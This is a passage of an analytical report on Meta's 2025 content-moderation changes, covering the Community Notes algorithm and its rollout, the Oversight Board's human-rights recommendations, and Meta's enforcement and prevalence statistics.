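| Warning about a scam | 56 of 80 | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 72% | 75% | Yes |
| False rumor about the minority | 64 of 80 | 12 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 76% | 73% | Yes |
| Accurate correction of the rumor | 16 of 80 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 24% | 27% | No |

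The attack on the politician has the most votes but fails, because the raters' party explains nearly all of its support. The system's main strength is that a large party cannot publish a note just by outnumbering the other. Its weakness appears in the third row, where a prejudice shared by Reds and Blues looks like a consensus because the two parties usually disagree. The formula predicts 73% approval from raters at the middle of the line, where the minority is, although all five minority members rejected the note.

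The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* describes this danger. South Asian organizations gave the Board some evidence that it had occurred on X in India, though the Board could not tell how common it was. The division the algorithm learns may not be political. If contributors in some country disagree mostly about a soccer star, the algorithm will learn that division and look for agreement across it. Experts told the Board that an algorithm could take several divisions into account at once, but Meta has not said that its own does.

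Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division among raters, besides the political one, in 212.9 million ratings on X. They interpret it as a division over trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second division, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Accounting for the second division would not necessarily get more of those notes published, because X would publish even fewer if it required agreement across both.

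### The evidence from X

Most of the Board's evidence on performance concerns X, because Meta gave the Board only a few general figures, in confidence. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that X published 8.3% of the notes users proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average of 26 hours. The Board also cited an average of 65.7 hours from *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), which counts from when the original post appears, not when someone writes the note. The median was 15.3 hours, so some very late notes raise the average.

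The Board also wrote in its opinion that 74% of misleading posts on X for which users had proposed accurate notes never showed those notes. Mohammadi and colleagues trace this figure to a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate on the US presidential election. The rate for all subjects may be lower, because elections are among the hardest subjects for a system that needs agreement between opponents.

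A low publication rate is partly intentional, since the algorithm is supposed to reject partisan and poorly sourced notes. Contributors also submit many notes to argue that a post needs no note. But *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that X later stopped showing 30.2% of the notes it displayed between November 2022 and July 2024.

There is also good evidence that notes help when they appear. In experiments that Mohammadi and colleagues review, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post. Other studies found that users generally prefer notes to plain warning labels because notes explain what is wrong. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) found that contributors and notes became less ideologically divided after X adopted the current type of algorithm in March 2022, with no loss of quality. The main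 problem is that notes appear late. One reviewed study found that reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but by then a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

X may also be running short of raters. Users submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, but ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). AI now writes many of X's notes. Meta told the Board that it does not plan to let AI systems submit notes, though people may use AI to help write them.

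### The Board's advice on other countries

In November 2025 the Board accepted Meta's request for a policy advisory opinion. Meta asked which factors should lead it to exclude a country from the expansion of Community Notes, and how to weigh them. It did not ask whether expanding Community Notes was a good idea, whether fact-checking worked, or which of the two was better. The Board published its answer on March 26, 2026, and neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion.

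| Situation in a country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Omit until Meta proves that it can protect contributors' identities |
| History of large disinformation networks | Omit at first, until tests show that the safeguards work |
| Crisis or long-running conflict | Do not introduce |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Omit |
| Languages that Meta cannot support properly | Delay |
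| Major election with serious risks that Meta cannot reduce | Do not introduce before or during the election |
| Violent divisions that do not fit on a single line | Use extreme caution and test in easier countries first |

The Board gave most weight to cases where the notes themselves could do harm, for example by exposing a contributor to the police or turning people against a minority. It gave less weight to cases where notes would fail to stop misinformation. It offered no formula, but said that several moderate problems together could justify leaving a country out. Meta was to send the Board its criteria every six months, with evidence of how it had applied them to each country.

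The Board also saw benefits in Community Notes. It thought a note could be a more proportionate response than a fact-check that demotes the post. Notes could help where there are few professional fact-checkers, and anonymous contributors might use them to challenge a repressive government's claims. But the Board seriously doubted that notes could be Meta's main answer to harmful misinformation, partly because contributors often rely on fact-checkers' work.

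Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*, written by legal scholars who had made a submission to the Board, agreed with the Board's cautions. It acknowledged that free-expression advocates may consider fact-checking paternalistic, and that others may find a crowd of users more democratic than a panel of experts.

Meta accepted the advice in part. In its *Community Notes PAO* (2025), updated in June 2026, Meta said it would consider the Board's criteria, possibly in a "risk matrix", and keep the Board informed. It did not commit to excluding any country or type of country.

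### The Latin American test

On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Argentina, Mexico, Nicaragua and Venezuela, but not Brazil. People there can sign up to write and rate notes, but the public will not see any notes during the test, and fact-checking continues. Meta will consider publishing notes and "transitioning away from our third-party fact checking program" once it is confident that the system works well, but it has given no date.

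Testing Community Notes without publishing them avoids the risk of a harmful note appearing, but contributors still face risk because Meta collects their notes and ratings as soon as they take part. The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies the organizations in Meta's program, objected that Meta had chosen countries the Board had warned about. The network cited arbitrary detention of dissidents in Nicaragua, disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, and instability in Venezuela, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. Meta did not address the criticism directly.

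The next day the Board's co-chairs welcomed the decision to test before launching, but agreed that some of the 16 countries have the risks the Board had described. They made three demands (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta should base each launch decision on an analysis of that country's risks, and the co-chairs noted that they had not yet received the first report on Meta's criteria. Meta should also review how notes perform in the United States and release the data before it expands. Finally, it should not end fact-checking because Community Notes exist or succeed, since Meta had told the Board that the two serve different purposes. Meta's position on this last point is hard to defend, because it used that difference to question a comparison of the two systems but now plans to replace one with the other.

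LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, asked Meta to use notes to complement independent fact-checking. Fourteen organizations in the region take part in Meta's fact-checking program, including the news agency AFP. Its global news director, Phil Chetwynd, argued that note contributors need accurate journalism to cite, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). These organizations have a stake in the program's survival, but the research on X supports Chetwynd's point about sources.

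### Meta's figures and outside counts

When Meta announced the test, it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes in the United States. A year earlier, it had reported about 70,000 contributors and 15,000 proposed notes, only 6% of which had been published. The program has grown, but these totals do not show how quickly notes appear or how many false posts receive none.

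*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compared the 50,000 notes with the 49.34 million pieces of content that carried fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025. The two numbers count different things. One fact-check can produce many labels, because Meta's software finds copies of a false claim and labels them too. Meta can also add a note to nearly identical posts in the same app, but only if contributors agree. Mündges also pointed out that Meta has not said what result would lead it to keep fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

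Meta says it now adds notes to twice as many American posts a day as it labeled under fact-checking. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, accepted in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* that this might be true but found that the notes cover different posts. Of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025, only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its program was newer than X's and needed time.

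The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote since the change. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the vote and used an AI model to sort them by subject. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had barred its fact-checkers from checking, so in this respect notes cover more than the old program did. But many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

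Mantzarlis had to collect the notes from a data feed behind a Meta web page that displays about 40 recent ones. Meta had told the Board that it would publish data comparable to X's, including the ratings and the notes that fail. It had not done so by November 4 and declined to comment on its plans.

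## The call for human rights assessments and Meta's answer

The Board could not reverse the January changes, so it asked Meta to find out whom they harmed and to reduce the harm. In its April decisions, the Board complained that Meta's changes were "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and that Meta had told the public nothing about "what, if any, prior human rights due diligence it performed". Both criticisms are about how Meta made the changes, and only the minority in the transgender videos case said that the new Hateful Conduct policy itself conflicted with Meta's human rights responsibilities. Members disagreed sharply about the posts, but nobody dissented from the complaint about haste in the published decisions.

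### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing work to identify, prevent, track and report the harm it may do to people's rights. The Board cited three passages of the UN Guiding Principles:

- **Principle 13:** a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products, even when someone else does the harm. On a social network, that someone is usually a user.
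- **Principle 17(c):** due diligence should be continuous, because the risks change as the company and its surroundings change.
- **Principle 18:** a company should assess actual and possible harms with the help of experts, and should consult the people it might affect. The UN's commentary recommends doing this before major decisions, including changes of policy.

The Board did not cite Principle 21 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which covers the publication of human rights assessments. Under that principle, companies should be ready to explain how they deal with harm, especially when affected people raise concerns, and should give enough information for outsiders to judge the response. Because companies may protect legitimate business secrets, Meta does not have to release every internal memo, but it has to offer more than an assurance that it did the work.

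The Oversight Board noted that Meta would ordinarily do this work through its Policy Product Forum and would talk to the groups affected. The forum is an internal meeting where staff from different teams examine proposed rule changes. In January 2025, both the Board and Meta's outside civil rights advisers learned of the new hate speech rules too late to comment on them.

The argument for haste applies only to the enforcement changes. If Meta was wrongly removing hundreds of thousands of posts a day, as Kaplan's figures implied, months of consultation would have meant millions more mistakes. Meta had no similarly urgent reason to let users call gay people mentally ill.

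### Three requests for continuing work

The Board made nearly the same recommendation in three decisions, each time for different people. The decision on the transgender videos covers LGBTQIA+ people, including minors. The one on the Polish and German posts covers immigrants, especially refugees and asylum seekers. The apartheid flag decision covers "global majority regions", which roughly means Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. In each case, Meta should:

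1. identify how the new rules and enforcement may harm these people;
2. take measures to prevent or reduce the harm, and monitor whether they work;
3. report to the Board every six months, and to the public as soon as it can.

The Oversight Board asked Meta for more than a single study, although the Washington Examiner described the recommendation as a request to analyze the changes' "human rights impact" and the Board used similar words in its own announcement. A human rights impact assessment would complete the first step, but the Board will consider the recommendation carried out only when Meta regularly supplies "robust data and analysis" on how well its measures work.

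The Board also asked for less than its criticism might suggest. It did not ask Meta to restore the old rules or publish any assessment it had made before January 7. Meta could therefore satisfy all three recommendations without showing whether it had assessed the human rights impact of its changes in advance.

### Less automation in countries in crisis

About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States. The Board asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would affect some countries more than others, especially those with a current or recent crisis such as an armed conflict. With less automation, Meta depends more on users to report violations, which works well only if users know the rules and Meta reads their reports.

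The Board had found that Meta enforced its December 2023 update to the hate speech policy worldwide for many months but published it only in American English. Users elsewhere saw an outdated translation until the Board asked about it. The Board had also found that, in the Polish and German cases, Meta did not prioritize users' reports for review and did not tell those users that it hadn't.

Automation can also fail people in these countries by removing too much. The Board told Meta to study both wrongful removals and missed violations. It cited earlier cases in which Meta had wrongly removed a call for a women's protest in Cuba and a post reclaiming Arabic slurs, as well as hate speech that Meta had missed, including a post about homophobic violence in West Africa. Less automation could therefore help some people in a country and harm others.

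Meta has since written, in its *Human rights report* (2026) covering 2025, that it may search for hateful conduct by default in countries in conflict or crisis, as it did in Libya after activating its Crisis Policy Protocol. This safeguard responds directly to the Board's concern, but "may" leaves the decision to Meta, which took a week to designate the UK as high-risk during the riots there. In May 2026, Meta gave a firmer answer about misinformation that could lead to violence in a crisis. The Board had asked it to search for such posts without waiting for outside partners to flag them, and Meta replied that it already did.

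### Meta's answer in June 2025

Meta answered the Oversight Board on June 20, 2025. It said it had assessed the risks before January 7 and had considered safeguards such as "the availability of other policies and user reports". It described its due diligence as continuous and consistent with the UN Guiding Principles. But it promised only to assess whether the Board's recommendation was feasible, and it combined the three versions of that recommendation into one item for future updates.

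If Meta did assess the risks, that settles the Board's doubt about whether it had done any assessment. But Meta did not say who made the assessment, whom they consulted or what they found. The two safeguards it named, user reports and its bullying policy, also offer less protection than they appear to. Users reported all three posts in the UK riots case, but nobody at Meta looked at them until the Board selected the case. The bullying policy covers misgendering, but a private adult who is misgendered has to report the post personally.

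In its 2026 human rights report, Meta repeated almost word for word its earlier statement that it had assessed the risks, but did not publish the assessment. It based the whole report on a 2022 company-wide study of its most serious human rights risks, which could not have examined rules that Meta wrote years later. Meta also said it discussed the effects of the January changes with rights groups, academics and regulators during 2025. Consultation after a decision can still improve the policy, but Principle 18 is meant to inform the decision itself.

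Meta's best defense, in the same report, is that the looser speech rules, reduced automation and end of American fact-checking address the risk that its own moderation limits free expression. Wrongful removals do violate people's rights, and a company that takes the UN Guiding Principles seriously should try to reduce them. But Meta devotes several paragraphs to these benefits and two or three sentences to the risk of more hateful content. It was more open in 2022, when it published due diligence on end-to-end encryption, another change with benefits for some users and dangers for others.

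### The recommendation's progress

Meta repeated its answer in its half-yearly report to the Board in August 2025 (Turner's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, 2025). In March 2026, Meta wrote that it had "begun considering options for addressing aspects of this recommendation" but was still assessing whether they were feasible. It promised more detail in its next report. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table last updated on June 5, 2026, still listed the status as "assessing feasibility". If Meta had accepted the recommendation in June 2025, its first six-monthly update would have been due that December.

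This category also makes Meta's overall record look better. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said the company had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations. A recommendation can count toward that 80% for years without Meta doing anything the Board asked for.

Meta has been quicker to accept narrower requests about hateful conduct. In February 2026, it agreed to give users a chance to correct a post that might break the Hateful Conduct policy. In April, it agreed to check whether the data that trains its detection software includes hateful uses of emojis, and to watch for such posts around major sporting events like the World Cup. These measures could reduce harm, and some might belong in a proper response to the Board's broader request, but they would not reveal the effects of the January 2025 changes.

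### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

Meta has published some evidence about its enforcement since January 2025, and the first results looked good. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by about half from the last quarter of 2024. By August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

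SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, objected that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. Meta removed about 1.6 billion pieces of content worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, down from nearly 2.4 billion in the previous quarter, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*.

A simple example shows why the number of mistakes is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose that Meta removes 100 posts and 15% of the removals are wrong. If it then removes half as many posts with the same accuracy, its mistakes also fall by half:

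| Situation | Removals | Mistakes | Correct removals | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| Half the removals, same accuracy | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 15% |
| A third fewer removals, half the mistakes | 67 | 7.5 | 59.5 | 11% |

The last row is closer to the figures for early 2025. If American removals fell by a third, as they did worldwide, a 50% fall in mistakes means accuracy also improved. SMEX's explanation would then account for much, but not all, of the reduction in mistakes. This is only a rough estimate because Meta has not published the American removal figure alongside its claim about mistakes.

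Fewer mistakes also benefit the people whose posts stay up, whatever happens to the rate. But in the second row, Meta spares 7.5 innocent posts and also makes 42.5 fewer correct removals, so those rule-breaking posts stay up unless users report them. Whether someone likes this trade will depend on whether they think most of those 42.5 posts are merely rude or drive minorities off the platform. The totals don't show which kind is more common.

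In December 2025, Meta began to publish a better measure, "enforcement precision", which is the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, so about 9% and 8% of removals were wrong. Kaplan had estimated 10–20% for December 2024, so accuracy has probably improved, though his estimate was too loose to show by how much. In late 2025, however, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

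Precision says nothing about the violations Meta misses. A company that removed one post a year, correctly, would score 100%.

### How much harmful content people see

Meta tracks missed violations by "prevalence", its estimate of the percentage of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Meta says prevalence has stayed about the same in most areas since January 2025. The main exception is violent and graphic content, a category for disturbing images rather than threats. The table shows its prevalence on Facebook, with Meta's explanations. The first two figures come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and the rest from Meta's reports.

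| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta was trying to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
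| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

On these figures, violent and graphic content has roughly tripled, to about one in 500 views. But Meta changed how it measures prevalence during this period. It adopted the new procedures for reviewers, and in March 2026 it said its next figures would rely partly on AI tools. Some of the increase may therefore result from a change in what Meta counts.

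Meta wrote that violent and graphic content had increased on Facebook in the second quarter of 2025 "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes", and that it had since improved its enforcement guidance. Two quarters later, it credited changes in automated detection with a decrease, which partly reversed people's increased exposure to this content. Automation can also improve without becoming more intrusive. In the first half of 2026, Meta reduced the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by using large language models to find posts it had been missing.

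The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, according to Particle.news, and rose again in the third quarter. Meta attributed the second increase largely to the new labeling.

None of these reports lists hateful conduct among the exceptions, but prevalence counts only views of content that breaks Meta's current rules. Meta now allows the claim that most migrants are thieves, for example, so views of it no longer count. Such posts could become much more common while Meta's measure of hateful conduct stays flat or falls. To find out what the new rules did, Meta would have to apply its old definitions to a sample of recent posts or ask the people those posts attack.

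Outside groups have tried to fill this gap. A GLAAD study found that anti-LGBTQ+ content had increased on Meta's platforms since the changes, according to The Advocate. GLAAD campaigns against the new policy, so its findings need checking, but they don't necessarily contradict Meta's, since people may see more hostile posts without seeing more that break the rules. Meta's figures are also averages for the United States or the whole world, so they cannot show whether immigrants in Germany or gay people in West Africa are worse off, which is the kind of question the Board wanted answered.

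### Errors before the 2026 elections

On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections, the Board's co-chairs accused Meta of "recurring enforcement failures" in protecting elections. The Oversight Board (2026) said Meta had wrongly removed accounts of political activists during protests in the United States, including the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump. It said Meta had also wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics alleged suppression.

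The co-chairs did not blame the January changes for either error. The cutback in automation probably did not cause the Brazilian error, since Meta kept searching automatically for fraud. But the co-chairs held Meta to its January promise of more speech and fewer mistakes, and said it had "more work to do". They shared Zuckerberg's complaint that Meta silenced people who had broken no rule, which they said was still happening.

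Meta already has a program to prevent this kind of mistake, called cross-check, which can give important accounts an extra human review before Meta acts against them. The co-chairs asked why No Kings was not enrolled. In March, Meta had told the Board that its regional teams could now nominate accounts for this protection before major political events.

An average precision of 91% does not reveal such failures, because the loss of a protest movement's account counts as only one mistake among millions. The co-chairs said Meta often publishes measures of its activity, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but none of how well it protects elections. The Board had asked for such measures after Brazil's 2022 election. In its March report, Meta said it had built the systems to track errors in its mistake-prevention programs and would decide how to publish the main results after checking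 the data.
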